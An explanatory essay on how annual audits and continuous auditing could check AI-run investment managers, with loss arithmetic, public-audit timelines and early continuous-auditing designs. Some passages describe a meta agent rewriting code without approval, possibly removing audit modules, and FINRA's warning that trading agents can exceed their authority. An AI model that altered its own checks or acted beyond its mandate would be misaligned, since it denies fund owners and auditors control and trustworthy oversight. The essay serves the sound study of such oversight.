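# Continuous Auditing and Annual Audits as Checks on Automated Investment Managers

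## Audits, continuous auditing and automated investment managers

An audit is an examination of an organisation's accounts or conduct by someone who had no part in them. The auditor gathers evidence of what the organisation did and gives an opinion on whether it met a standard (accounting rules, a law, a contract). The auditor then reports to people who rely on the organisation but cannot inspect it themselves, such as shareholders, lenders, pension scheme members or a legislature.

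Owners or their representatives normally commission an audit. Shareholders of a listed company vote on the auditor, usually after a board committee has proposed one, and the company pays the fee. A public body often cannot choose its auditor, because a statute names one.

The word "audit" covers more than the yearly check of a company's books. McGraw Hill's *Describe the Different Kinds of Audits, Auditors, and Audit Firm Organizations*, an appendix to an auditing textbook, warns that the terminology is confusing because audit work and the people who do it vary so much. It helps to separate what the auditor is asking from whom the auditor works for.

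A financial audit independently examines whether accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on them. A compliance audit examines whether conduct followed the rules. For an investment fund, the main rules are in the mandate, which sets out in writing the objectives, limits and prohibitions under which the fund's manager may invest. A performance audit examines whether an organisation used public money economically, efficiently and effectively. Suppose a manager buys overpriced shares all year. If the mandate permits those shares, and the books record each purchase at the price paid and each holding at its market value, both the financial and the compliance audit can end in a clean opinion. Only a performance audit would examine whether the purchases were good investments.

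External auditors belong to independent accounting firms and address their opinion to the owners. Internal auditors are usually employees who report to the board and senior management, and outsiders seldom see their reports. A state audit office, such as the National Audit Office in Britain or the Government Accountability Office in the United States, audits government and reports to the legislature or the public. A large public fund may have an accounting firm audit its accounts, an internal unit test its controls, and a state audit office examine whether it serves the public well.

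### Continuous auditing and continuous monitoring

Most of this work is done after the fact. A year's financial audit appears some months after the year closes. Internal auditors also often test controls on a cycle, perhaps months after the business activity took place, according to *Continuous Auditing and Monitoring*, a 2025 guide from the Institute of Internal Auditors.

Continuous auditing attempts to close that gap. A widely quoted definition comes from a 1999 joint research report by the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants (CICA) and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). They described a method for independent auditors to give written assurance through a series of reports "issued simultaneously with, or a short period of time after, the occurrence of events" that the reports cover.

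That wording fits an external auditor who signs an opinion each time. The practice developed mainly among internal auditors, who had been working on such tests since the late 1980s. The IIA defines it more loosely, as ongoing, technology-enabled assessments of risks and controls that use larger samples of transactions than a periodic audit would. Both definitions describe ongoing, technology-based testing by auditors, with results at or soon after the events tested. Neither definition sets a time limit for those results. A nightly script can qualify, as can an embedded audit module, which is auditor's code inside the trading application.

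Continuous monitoring is management's ongoing checking of its own operations and controls, and on a screen it looks almost the same as continuous auditing. The IIA separates the two using its three lines model, which sets out who answers for risk within an organisation. Operational managers form the first line, and they own the risks and run the controls. Compliance and risk departments form the second line, and they watch and challenge the first. Continuous monitoring belongs to these two lines. Continuous auditing belongs to the third line, internal audit, which gives the board an independent view of the other two.

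In a fund, the first line would be the team that operates the investment system. A script might compare every trade with the mandate's limit on holdings in any one country. Running this script is monitoring if the compliance department does it, but auditing if internal audit does it and reports to the board. The difference is who receives the result and whether that person has a reason to play it down. Internal auditors also test the monitoring, for instance by checking that the compliance script still covers every market in which the fund trades. The IIA adds that they can audit continuously even where management does no monitoring. External auditors and state audit offices are outside the three lines.

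### What an automated manager does

An automated manager is an AI system that decides and executes investments within a mandate, without human approval of each transaction. Computers have traded for decades, but mostly by fixed rules. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agentic systems from classical trading algorithms by their ability to adapt. A classical algorithm executes a predetermined strategy, whereas an agentic system pursues objectives that people have given it by setting intermediate goals, choosing its own steps and altering its strategy as markets change. An auditor can check a fixed-rule program against its rule, but for an adaptive system the mandate may be the only stable text to check against.

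*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) describes a system designed for institutional investors. All three authors are co-founders of Altbridge, a New York company. The system consists of 44 agents, each a language model with tools and a defined job. It carries out strategic asset allocation, the long-run division of a fund among broad classes such as American shares, government bonds and gold.

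One agent classifies the state of the economy as expansion, late-cycle, recession or recovery. Agents for the separate asset classes, 18 of them in the worked example, then estimate returns and volatilities, and another agent estimates how the classes move together. A further 21 agents use these estimates to build one portfolio each, by methods ranging from equal weighting to elaborate optimisation. One of the 21 searches the literature for a method the others do not use, and another makes its portfolio as different from the rest as it can while keeping expected return per unit of risk above a set minimum. Each of the 21 then critiques two others and ranks its top five, and the system converts the rankings into points. A "chief risk officer" agent scores every candidate, and a "chief investment officer" agent combines the candidates into one allocation and writes a memo for the board. According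 to Ang and colleagues, a run takes minutes, while teams of specialists would need days or weeks.

The system's mandate is an investment policy statement, which institutional investors already write for their human managers. In the worked example, its hard limits restrict the system to 18 asset classes and cap tracking error, a measure of how far returns may stray from those of a benchmark, at 6%. The return target, the volatility band of 8–12% and the maximum peak-to-trough fall of 25% are soft, so the system may miss them if the miss is flagged and justified in the memo. In a single illustrative run in March 2026, it missed two of these soft targets. Expected volatility was 7.54%, and the portfolio's worst fall in a simulation over 1996–2026 was 25.6%. Tracking error was 2.41%, well below its cap.

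An auditor can use arithmetic to check compliance with the hard limits. For a soft target, the auditor must judge whether the reason in the memo was good enough, and two competent auditors may disagree. A full written record also does not make the outcome easy to follow, and someone who read only the votes would have misjudged the final weights. The method that the agents ranked 19th out of 21 received the largest weight in the final mix, 11.1%, while the one they ranked first received 3.1%. Ang and colleagues regard this as intended, because the last stage favoured portfolios close to the average of all 21 over portfolios with many votes.

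The "meta agent" is the part of the design that most affects auditing. After each rebalancing, it compares past forecasts with actual returns over a rolling three-year window, looks for systematic errors, and rewrites the other agents' instructions and Python code. A person must approve changes above a materiality threshold, but smaller ones take effect without approval. The meta agent cannot alter the policy statement or the files on compliance with it, and the system logs every change with the evidence and reasoning behind it. Even so, the system an auditor examined in March may have changed by June, and several changes below the threshold could add up to a large one that nobody approved.

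Re-running a past decision is also hard. Ang and colleagues keep all numerical work in ordinary code, which anyone can repeat exactly, but the language models' judgements can differ between runs even when the prompt and settings are identical. Once a provider retires a model, no one can repeat its judgements. Ang and colleagues' remedy is to archive the prompts, outputs and model versions behind each decision.

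### Real money in late 2026

The Self-Driving Portfolio describes a system of agents that makes a recommendation to an investment committee, so it is not a fully automated manager. Ang and colleagues present their run as an illustration and report no live results. They note that the degree of autonomy is a policy choice, because the same agents would work with less supervision if the policy statement set looser bounds.

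Bridgewater Associates, an American hedge fund manager, is the clearest case of a large firm with AI in charge of investment logic. Fortune (2024) covered the launch of its $2 billion machine-learning fund, for which staff were to help with risk management, data and trade execution. Bridgewater states in *Risks Associated with Use of AI Tools* that its AI generates the investment logic that the strategy implements. The trade site HedgeCo.Net wrote in *Bridgewater* (2026) that the strategy's assets were reportedly above $5 billion.

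A smaller firm, the Swiss company Smart Wealth, may have gone further. According to Angelo Calvello's *Eighteen Months ago, I Wrote About How AI Agents Could Be Used* (Institutional Investor, August 2026), its founder led the team behind a system that made forecasts and portfolio decisions with no human intervention at the point of decision. An industrial conglomerate used an early version for its own pension fund in the 2000s, long before language models. Calvello is an unpaid adviser to Smart Wealth, which is a reason to discount his enthusiasm somewhat. He has less reason to play down the rest of the industry, where he finds that most managers who claim to use AI agents use them for efficiency, not for autonomous investment decisions.

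Executives at big hedge funds gave a similar account at a New York conference in October 2026, covered in Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. Some Citadel teams have built AI versions of themselves that do independent research, but the firm encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings, not to form the investment case. Man Group's chief investment officer warned of "cognitive surrender", his phrase for staff relying too heavily on AI output. Ang and colleagues see the same danger in their own design if a committee approves the board memo without really reading it.

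Software can already trade in private accounts. *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let customers connect AI assistants since June 2026, and that the assistants can trade within limits the customer sets. It also reports a warning from FINRA, which oversees American brokers, that such agents can act beyond their authority. The German broker Scalable Capital, which has more than a million customers, followed in August, according to *Scalable Capital To Allow AI Agents To Manage Investment Portfolios* (Faridi, 2026).

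Automated systems execute trades in small accounts without a person involved at each step, and AI produces the investment logic for portfolios worth billions of dollars. None of these cases combines the two at the scale of a large public fund. Bridgewater's $5 billion would be half a percent of a $1 trillion fund.

### A trillion-dollar example

Suppose an automated manager runs a public fund of 1 trillion dollars, about the size of the largest sovereign wealth and public pension funds, and makes one reallocation a minute, day and night. That comes to 1,440 decisions a day and about 526,000 a year. Spending ten minutes reviewing each decision would take 240 hours for every day of trading, which would occupy 30 people working eight-hour days. A fund of this size could afford to employ them, but ten minutes may not be enough to judge an investment decision.

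Now suppose the manager develops a fault that costs the fund 0.01% of its value, or $100 million, a day. The manager might, for example, pay slightly too much on every trade, at an average cost of about $69,000 per decision. Nobody would notice this from the fund's total value, because ordinary market movements are far larger. If the fault isn't corrected, it costs $3 billion in 30 days and $36.5 billion in a year, or 3.65% of the fund.

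Two stretches of time determine the bill. The first is the reporting delay, *D*: the time from the start of the fault to the report that discloses it. The second, *H*, is the time from that report until someone halts the fault. With both in days, and ignoring compounding,

loss = $100 million × (*D* + *H*).

Auditors work mainly on *D*. The value of a smaller *D* depends on the purpose of the audit, and people who call for "more auditing" of AI systems can mean quite different things.

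An audit may be meant to inform the fund's owners, in which case a late report still has value. A legislature that learns of a $36.5 billion loss a year later can dismiss those responsible, rewrite the mandate or decide that no machine should run the fund. An audit that finds no problems is also informative because it gives the owners better grounds for trusting the accounts.

An audit can also deter misconduct before any report exists, because people expect to be audited. Deterrence requires someone who foresees the audit and stands to lose by it. In an automated fund, that clearly includes the executives, the engineers and the software suppliers, but it is much less clear that it includes the software itself. Deterrence also does little to prevent unintended faults, except when fear of the auditor makes people test their systems more carefully.

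The most demanding expectation of an audit is that it stop or correct errors, which the auditor depends on others to do. Under the three lines model, management is responsible for corrective action. The IIA lists benefits of detecting irregularities early, but with the condition "if acted on". Suppose a continuous test in the example fund catches the fault within one minute, but only the investment committee may suspend the manager, and the committee meets once a quarter. *D* is then close to zero and *H* may be 90 days. The fund loses up to 9 billion dollars, nearly all of it after the auditor has reported the fault.

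## How the annual audit works and how late its findings arrive

In an annual audit, the auditor gives an opinion on a whole year, so the opinion comes after the year has ended and *D* runs to months. But auditors plan the audit and test controls during the year, and their findings can reach management well before the opinion comes out.

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is an example of this sequence. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), part of the central bank, runs the fund, which holds investments worth about 21 trillion kroner (roughly $2 trillion). The accounting firm EY audits the fund's accounts, and its opinion on the 2025 accounts is in NBIM's *Annual report 2025*.

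### From planning to opinion

Auditors first identify where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and plan the most work there. For 2025, EY singled out the valuation of investments and the IT systems behind the accounts.

At this stage auditors also decide how large an error must be to count as material, meaning that it could affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. EY considers errors both individually and in total, but gives no figure. In practice auditors set a threshold, which for a fund is commonly a small percentage of its assets, and test to a somewhat lower amount to allow for errors they will miss. If the auditor of the trillion-dollar example fund chose 1%, the accounts could contain an error of $9 billion and still receive a clean opinion.

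An error too small to matter in a fund's accounts can still be a serious breach of its mandate. In 2023 Norges Bank's Supervisory Council, which oversees the bank for parliament, learned of a "material breach" of the fund's mandate: an error in calculating the currency distribution of the benchmark index for bonds. The error left the fund with slightly too many American bonds and cost 980 million kroner, about $92 million, according to a Financial Times article quoted in Ingram's *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million*. That is about 0.006% of the $1.5 trillion the article gives as the fund's size, and roughly what the fault in the example fund costs in a single day.

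Some months before the year end, auditors begin testing controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors. If the controls worked, the auditor can test fewer individual transactions later. At the Norwegian fund, EY tested controls over valuation, access to IT systems and changes to those systems. Controls over system changes would be central for an automated manager. In the design by Ang and colleagues, small changes to the agents' code take effect without human approval. An auditor could test whether the system logs every change and sends the large ones to a person, but a pass would not be evidence that the new code invests well.

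Auditors normally report interim findings to management first, and often to nobody else, but Australia publishes them. The *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities*, from the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), covers 27 of the largest government bodies. The main controls worked effectively at 13 of them and, apart from particular weaknesses, at the other 14. The ANAO sent the 2025–26 edition to Parliament on 25 June 2026, five days before the financial year ended. In its year-end work, the ANAO traced 45% of all its findings to IT controls, particularly security.

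When the fund closes its books at year end, the auditor checks the cut-off, which means checking that each transaction is recorded in the right year. If a fund agrees to buy shares on 31 December and pays on 2 January, the December accounts should include both the shares and the money owed for them. An automated manager that makes a decision every minute will have trades in progress at midnight. Recording a few of them in the wrong year could make one year's results look better and the next year's look worse.

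Auditors then test a sample of transactions. If the example fund recorded 1% of its 526,000 yearly decisions wrongly, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one bad record about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it recorded only 0.1% wrongly, or 526 decisions, the chance would drop to 26%. Auditors therefore also test large or unusual transactions specifically.

EY checked valuations separately. It compared the recorded values of listed investments with outside market prices at the balance sheet date. Investments valued using market prices, or models that use market data, totaled 20.9 trillion kroner. The other 435 billion kroner, about 2%, was in assets such as unlisted buildings and wind farms, which NBIM values mainly from inputs that can't be observed in a market. For these, EY assessed the outside valuers' expertise and objectivity, and its own specialists reviewed a sample of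 the valuation reports.

Events in the weeks after the year end can also be evidence about the year-end values. If a company that owes the fund money goes bankrupt in January, it was probably already in trouble in December, so the fund lowers the December value of the debt. If markets crash in January for some new reason, the fund keeps the December values and describes the crash in a note. An automated manager that starts to malfunction in January is mostly a matter for the next audit.

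The opinion takes one of four forms. An auditor who accepts the accounts gives a clean, or "unmodified", opinion, and one who accepts them except for a stated problem gives a qualified opinion. An adverse opinion means the auditor concluded that the accounts as a whole are wrong. A disclaimer means the auditor gave no opinion because there was not enough evidence to form one. EY gave the Norwegian fund a clean opinion for 2025. EY describes its assurance as high but not a guarantee, and warns that fraud is harder to detect than error because people may collude, forge documents or override controls.

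Finally, the auditor sends its findings to people who can act on them. EY addresses its opinion to the Supervisory Council. In the United States, the GAO sends its audit of the federal government to the President and the leaders of both houses of Congress. The British Parliament follows up audit work in hearings. According to the NAO's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026), the office supported 57 sessions of the Committee of Public Accounts that year, usually two a week while Parliament sat.

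### Performance audits

Performance audits don't follow an annual schedule. The state audit office chooses a topic, often because it involves a lot of money or risk, and may examine several years of decisions at once. In May 2026, for example, the ANAO (2026) reported on how three public bodies handled freedom of information requests. It found that applicants had received at least some documents in 43% of the requests the auditors examined, a figure that an audit of the bodies' accounts would not have produced.

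An audit that covers several years suits investment, where skill takes years to show. But a state audit office chooses what to examine from across the whole government, so a fund may go a long time without such an audit.

### Calculating the delay

Suppose that a fault is equally likely to start at any moment in a year of length *T*, and that the auditor reports it at a time *L* after the year end. A fault that starts at time *s* runs for *T* − *s* until the year end and for *L* after that, so

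*D* = *T* + *L* − *s*.

The average delay is *T*/2 + *L*, because *s* averages *T*/2. The longest is *T* + *L*, for a fault that starts on the first day of the year. With *T* = 12 months and *L* = 4 months, the average is 10 months and the longest is 16. Even a fault that starts on the last day of the year runs for four months.

The example fund loses $100 million a day, or about $3.04 billion a month. Over 10 months it loses about $30 billion, and over 16 months about $49 billion, even if someone stops the fault on the day of the report.

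The same formula applies to recurring performance audits. If a state audit office examined the fund's investment decisions every five years and took a year to report, the average delay would be 42 months and the average loss about $128 billion.

All of these figures assume that the auditor finds the fault. A financial audit could miss the example manager's overpayments year after year, because the books record them correctly. The fund's own results might be a better clue. NBIM's *Strong return on the fund's investments* puts the Norwegian fund's 2025 return at 15.1%, 0.28 percentage points below its benchmark. A shortfall of 3.65 points would stand out against that gap, though the cause would not be clear from the number alone. NBIM presented those results on 29 January 2026, a week before EY signed its opinion.

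Interim work can shorten the delay a good deal. Suppose the auditor tests controls nine months into the year and tells management at once. Three quarters of the year's faults will have started by then, and finding one in month 9 instead of month 16 saves seven months. If the tests detect a share *p* of the faults then under way, the average delay in months is

10 − (0.75 × 7 × *p*) = 10 − 5.25*p*.

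Perfect tests would cut the average to 4.75 months and the average loss to about $14 billion. Tests that catch half of the faults would cut them to about 7.4 months and $22 billion. These reductions depend on managers acting on a warning that the public may not hear about until the following year.

Compounding makes little difference if the fund keeps losing 0.01% of its remaining money to the fault. The loss over 10 months falls from $30.4 billion to $29.9 billion because the fund is shrinking. If the missing money would otherwise have earned 5% a year, the loss is $31.2 billion. But if the fault's cost rises by 10% a month, perhaps because the manager trades more heavily on the same mistake, the total reaches $48 billion after 10 months and $109 billion after 16.

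### Deadlines and actual dates

Four months is a reasonable middle value for *L*, but real cases vary widely. EY signed its opinion on the Norwegian fund on 5 February 2026, 36 days after the year end. The U.S. Treasury's *Management's Discussion & Analysis* explains that American law gives the Treasury six months from 30 September to submit audited accounts for the whole federal government. GAO's *Financial Audit* (2026) came out 12 days before that deadline. English councils had until 27 February 2026 to publish audited accounts for the year to March 2025. The British government's combined accounts for that year, the Whole of Government Accounts, came out on 18 June 2026, which the NAO says was the earliest publication since the 2017–18 edition.

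| Accounts | Year end | Audit opinion or deadline | *L* (months) | Average delay (months) | Longest delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | 31 Dec 2025 | 5 Feb 2026 | 1.2 | 7.2 | 13.2 |
| US federal government | 30 Sept 2025 | 19 March 2026 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| English councils (deadline) | 31 March 2025 | 27 Feb 2026 | 10.9 | 16.9 | 22.9 |
| UK Whole of Government Accounts | 31 March 2025 | 18 June 2026 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 26.6 |

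Norway's auditors are about as quick as an annual cycle allows, but their findings still arrive an average of more than seven months after the events they cover. Six of those months are the average wait for the year to end, so faster work afterward can't remove them.

An audit that arrives on time may also lack a usable opinion. The GAO gave no opinion on the US government's main accounts, as in every year since it first audited them, for fiscal year 1997. It mainly blames the Department of Defense's financial management, poor records of dealings between agencies, and weaknesses in how the government prepares the statements. The audit still produced findings, including that 13 of 24 major agencies reported significant weaknesses in the controls over their information systems.

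### The English audit backlog

English councils show what happens when *L* grows too large. Auditors completed 1% of the 2022/23 audits by the deadline of 30 September 2023, six months after the year end, down from 12% on time a year earlier. These figures come from *May 2026 audit opinion data* (2026) by Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), which appoints the auditors of most English councils. The backlog grew to almost 1,000 audits, according to ICAEW's *More local government bodies receive disclaimed audit opinions* (2026). Civil Service World's *Whole of Government Accounts set to be disclaimed again* traces the crisis to the government's decision, more than a decade ago, to scrap the Audit Commission, which used to oversee council audits.

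In 2024 the government responded with "backstop" dates, by which councils must publish audited accounts even if the auditor has not gathered enough evidence. In that case the auditor issues a disclaimer or a qualified opinion. *Local audit reform*, a government policy page, gives 13 December 2024 as the backstop for every outstanding year up to 2022/23. That date was more than 20 months after the 2022/23 financial year ended.

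Auditors delivered most of their 2024/25 opinions in the eight weeks before the backstop. They had delivered 101 of 457 by the end of December 2025, according to PSAA's *December 2025 audit opinion data*, and 421 by the backstop, which left 36 outstanding. PSAA's *Local government audit opinion data* (2026) shows that 183 of the 421 opinions were clean. Auditors disclaimed 188 sets of accounts and qualified 43 because of the backstop, and they modified another 7 opinions for other reasons. By 31 July 2026, 16 months after the year end, they had delivered 440 opinions, according to PSAA's *August 2026 update* (2026).

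EY, which audits councils as well as the Norwegian fund, concludes in *From reset to recovery* that the backstops largely cleared the backlog but reduced assurance. If an auditor meets the deadline by disclaiming an opinion on the year in which a fault began, the next opportunity to report the fault comes with the following year's opinion, 12 months later. On the 2024/25 timetable, this would raise the average delay from 16.9 months to 28.9.

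A disclaimer in one year also tends to lead to another the next, because each year's accounts start from the previous year's closing balances. An auditor who could not verify those balances has trouble verifying the figures that depend on them. The government allowed five years for rebuilding assurance, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Progress has been slow. In UK Parliament's *Outcomes of the 27 February 2026 local audit backstop* (2026), the local government minister reported that almost 3% of the published 2024/25 opinions had moved to an unqualified opinion, which she described as fully restored assurance. Another 9% had moved from a disclaimer to a qualified opinion.

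Unaudited and disclaimed local accounts also affect the national accounts. The NAO has disclaimed the Whole of Government Accounts for three years running, and for 2024–25 it counted 280 submissions from English authorities that were unaudited or carried a disclaimer. Dunton (2026) reports in *NAO refuses to sign off Whole of Government Accounts for third year* that only 5% of the authorities supplied audited accounts on time. Senior Treasury official James Bowler told MPs that the Treasury preferred to publish sooner with whatever data councils had, at somewhat lower quality, rather than wait for more, Civil Service World reported.

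Councils had to publish draft accounts for 2025/26 by 30 June 2026, and their audited accounts are due by 31 January 2027. This makes *L* 10 months, four months longer than under the original deadline for 2022/23. A new Local Audit Office, which will appoint and oversee council auditors, opened on 1 December 2026 and takes on its powers in stages until April 2027. The minister Baroness Taylor said that problems in council accounts had "gone unnoticed until it was too late" (quoted in Eichler, *New Local Audit Office launched to oversee council accounts*, 2026). MHCLG, the ministry responsible for councils, has opened a consultation on publication deadlines for the 2028/29 and 2029/30 accounts (*Overhauling the local audit system*, 2026).

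### What a closed year provides

The annual cycle is slow partly because it allows work that is hard to do quickly. Closing the books gives the auditor one fixed set of figures, which shows what small errors add up to. Suppose that the example fund's accounts contain a new error of $100 million every day, always in the same direction, and that the auditor replaces the annual opinion with 365 daily ones. Each daily error is 0.01% of the fund, far below a 1% threshold, so every report could be clean. The total for the year would be $36.5 billion, more than three times the threshold. To catch this, an auditor who reports daily would need to keep a running total of uncorrected errors from some chosen date, which would in effect bring back an accounting period.

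Auditing a closed year also leaves time to collect evidence from outside the organisation. Auditors can ask banks to confirm balances, wait for valuers to finish, and see whether people who owed money in December pay it in January. Rolling reports could still use some outside evidence. Market prices are available every trading day, so an auditor could check most of the Norwegian fund's investments each evening. But nobody revalues assets like office buildings and wind farms daily, so a daily report would have to repeat an old valuation under a new date, making the figure look more recent than it was.

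The annual opinion is a single document, signed by a named accountant, that covers the whole year. Auditors can also sign rolling reports, but if a mistake in a March report affects 40 later ones, readers have to work out which of those are still reliable. Rolling reports would also make it harder for lawyers and legislators to establish what the auditor had vouched for and when.

If rolling reports replaced the annual audit, the public hearing would be the easiest part to lose. A parliamentary committee with 57 sessions a year for an entire government might give one fund a single hearing, but it could not hold one for every daily report, and most members would probably stop reading the reports after a few weeks. A legislature could keep a yearly hearing that draws on the rolling reports, but it would need to set the date in law, because continuous reports don't create one. The drawback of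 a fixed date is that everyone at the fund knows when the auditor will look and can tidy up beforehand.

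## How continuous auditing captures decisions as they happen

Continuous auditing removes the wait for the year end, which accounts for six months of the annual audit's average delay. But to test a transaction on the day it happens, an auditor needs same-day data, which most business software supplies only to the people who run the business. In the late 1980s, researchers developed two ways to give auditors this data. One puts the auditor's code inside the application, while the other leaves the application almost untouched and sends copies of its reports to a separate computer. A later approach mainly checks the settings of the organisation's controls rather than its transactions.

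### Audit code inside the application

In *Continuous Auditing of Database Applications* (2018, a reprint of their 1989 paper), Groomer and Murthy show how to build embedded audit modules into programs that use INGRES, an early relational database, which stores records in linked tables. They also present an interface for the auditor to read what the modules have stored.

Suppose an auditor wants to see every payment above $50,000 that lacks a second approval. The auditor specifies that condition, and a programmer adds it to the payments program, which then checks each payment as a clerk enters it. If a payment meets the condition, the program copies the amount, time, supplier and clerk's name to a table reserved for the auditor. The payment still goes ahead. The auditor searches the table later, perhaps that evening.

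Groomer and Murthy discuss using modules for both compliance tests, which check whether a control worked, and substantive tests, which check whether the amounts are right. In the example, finding the missing approval is a compliance test. Comparing the payment with the supplier's invoice as well would be a substantive test.

A module can capture details that exist only briefly, such as a bank account number that a clerk overwrites a minute later. But it copies only the transactions that meet criteria someone chose in advance. If a clerk splits a $90,000 payment into two of $45,000 and both fall below the module's threshold, neither appears in the auditor's table, and the auditor can't recover what the module never copied. Recording every transaction would avoid this but would require more storage.

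### The separate layer at Bell Laboratories

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built its auditing system for the company's internal auditors, who had to examine large systems that left no paper trail. *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems* (Vasarhelyi and Halper, 2018; first published in 1991) describes software that takes key measurements from such systems and displays them on the auditor's workstation. *The CPAS / CCM experiences* (Vasarhelyi, 1996) explains how the data reached the workstation.

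AT&T's mainframes already produced regular reports for the managers of each system. The team's only change to the application was to add an instruction to the mainframe's job script that sent a copy of each report to a second address. A gateway computer collected the copies at short intervals (Vasarhelyi gives ten minutes as an example) and mailed them to the workstation. There, a small program written for that report picked out the useful fields and put them in a database.

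The software then calculated what the team called metrics. For a billing system these included the number of bills due, the number held back because of serious errors, and the total amount billed. The software showed an alarm if any metric exceeded its standard.

It could also compare metrics with one another. In Vasarhelyi's long-distance billing example, local telephone companies send in tapes of call records, and AT&T's system turns them into datasets and finally into bills. On average 2.3 tapes make one dataset, a dataset holds 130,000 calls, and a call costs $0.71. A 25% discount applies to 47% of the calls. The expected billing per tape is therefore

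(130,000 / 2.3) × $0.71 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.47) ≈ $35,400.

If 100 tapes arrive and the company bills $3.0 million, billing is about 15% below the expected $3.54 million. The auditor can then check the ratio at each step to find where the calls were lost. These averages can hide large differences between suppliers. In the same example, the ratio of tapes to datasets was 0.7 for independent telephone companies and 2.7 for the Bell companies, so a standard of 2.3 would fit neither group well.

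Vasarhelyi recommends four levels of alarm. The first and lowest covers faults in the audit system itself. The second reports minor operational problems to the managers running the process. The third reports more serious problems to the auditor and triggers a special audit. The fourth warns the auditors and top management of a crisis.

The auditors could also look at a trend on screen. *The coming age of continuous monitoring and auditing* (Vasarhelyi, 2011) reproduces one screen, which plots the share of accounts successfully billed at one site on 13 days in March and April. The share was 95% or higher on ten of those days, and 85%, 67% and 23% on the other three. By the time an auditor arrived after the year end, all the late bills might have gone out, leaving little sign that anything had gone wrong.

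The team tested its prototype on two very large financial systems. Collecting the knowledge for it was the hardest part, because it was scattered across manuals, system charts, managers, auditors and the software itself. Vasarhelyi expected the approach to cost more to start than a traditional audit but to examine the system more deeply. He also admits the team did very little to validate the rules it built into the prototype. The 1996 paper doesn't report how many faults the prototype caught or how much money it saved, so it is better evidence that the design was workable than that it saved more than it cost.

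### Intrusion, processing load and tampering

An embedded module changes the program that does the organisation's work, so a badly written one could slow or even stop it. Vasarhelyi advises installing these modules when a system is due for a major revision anyway. The Bell team regarded copied reports as the first phase and embedded modules as the next, because modules would give the auditor far more detail. Vasarhelyi also mentions a compromise that uses the logs of changes that databases keep for backup and recovery. An auditor who copies those logs to another machine gets individual transactions without adding code to the application.

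Processing load would be a small concern for the trillion-dollar example fund, though it mattered a great deal on 1980s mainframes. Vasarhelyi's slides describe the Brazilian bank Unibanco running 25 automated procedures over more than 5 million customer accounts every day. The example manager makes only 1,440 decisions a day. If each left 10 megabytes of instructions, data and output, a year's records would come to about 5.3 terabytes, which fits on one large hard disk. The IIA still tells audit departments to make sure their access doesn't affect the live system's performance. A manager that acts once a minute has time to spare for this, though the condition could be hard to meet for a trading firm that competes on microseconds.

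Tampering is a more serious problem for both designs. Anyone who can change the application can probably switch off a module inside it, and a database administrator may be able to edit the auditor's table. An automated manager could also remove a module accidentally. In the design by Ang and colleagues, the meta agent rewrites other agents' code, and an ordinary rewrite could drop the module if it were part of that code.

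With the Bell design, staff can't alter a report after it reaches the auditor's machine, provided the auditor controls that machine. They can still falsify a report before sending it, or stop sending reports. The auditor can easily notice a missing report, but would struggle to spot a false one without another source to compare it with.

Both designs also depend on the audited organisation's staff. Programmers have to install a module and check that it still works after each update. With the separate layer, somebody has to warn the auditor when report formats change, because an extra column could make the extraction program read the wrong field. With either design, the auditor needs help to understand the data. The IIA recommends finding out who can modify or delete data and when it was last updated, confirming assumptions with the application's programmers, and comparing the data with other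 sources. Of these checks, the comparison depends least on what the people under audit tell the auditor.

Comparing sources is much easier from a separate layer. Business software typically lacks checks that follow data from one application into another because it doesn't control the passage between them, according to an explanation quoted in Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008). A module inside a single application has the same limitation. *ACL Brings Real-Time Audit to Bear at Siemens* (Woodie, 2008) reports that when Siemens, the German engineering group, began monitoring its purchases in 2008, the project was to cover 1,300 subsidiaries and other entities. Of these, 800 used SAP's business software and 500 used other software. Building modules into that many installations would have been a huge job.

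### Watching the settings instead of the transactions

Organisations enforce many rules through software settings, such as the largest payment a clerk can approve or the list of people who can change a supplier's bank details. An auditor can check these settings instead of each payment.

Siemens tried this in a pilot with its American IT audit department, a few years before the purchasing project. *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (Alles, Brennan and colleagues, 2018; first published in 2006) describes a completely independent system that ran on top of the company's software with read-only access. This design avoids most of the intrusion of an embedded module, and a mistake by the auditor can't alter a payment or a setting.

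To save time and money, the team followed the existing internal audit programme closely. But that programme was for human auditors, and it mixed steps a computer could carry out with steps that needed judgement, so the team had to separate them. For example, a computer can check that the person who creates a supplier's record can't also approve payments to that supplier, but it has more trouble telling whether the approver reads the invoices or just clicks "approve".

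Alles and colleagues concluded that people grossly underestimate how much of an auditor's procedure and judgement can become formal rules. Vasarhelyi, who worked on the pilot, estimated in his 2011 slides on the Siemens projects that fixed rules could monitor roughly 20–40% of the controls, and that "maybe" another 20–40% could be converted into a form that a computer could monitor. That would leave between 20% and 60% that still need a person. He also called business software of this kind "very opaque". The pilot showed that preventing floods of alarms was critical.

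Some of what remained was what Vasarhelyi had earlier called "soft controls", such as supervision. He gives the example of a company that automates its sales invoices. The computer takes over the numbering and arithmetic, but a supervisor no longer signs off the work, so the company loses the "sniff test", the ability to notice that something looks odd. An automated manager also has no supervisor looking at each order. An auditor can confirm from the settings that the limits are in force, but the settings can't replace a person who would have wondered why the fund was buying so much copper.

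Under the IIA's current advice on control settings, the auditor first establishes a baseline of how each important control is set and whether it works. In later tests, the auditor compares the current setting with the baseline and, if it has changed, checks whether somebody authorised the change. One reason the IIA gives is that controls over IT often deteriorate before errors show up in the data. A check on settings can therefore give a warning before any transaction has gone wrong, which neither of the older designs can do if it covers only transactions.

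The tests don't have to run in real time. The IIA suggests checking for duplicate invoices daily, testing purchase cards monthly, and testing payroll every pay period. It suggests checking automated controls, whose settings seldom change, on the IT department's software release schedule.

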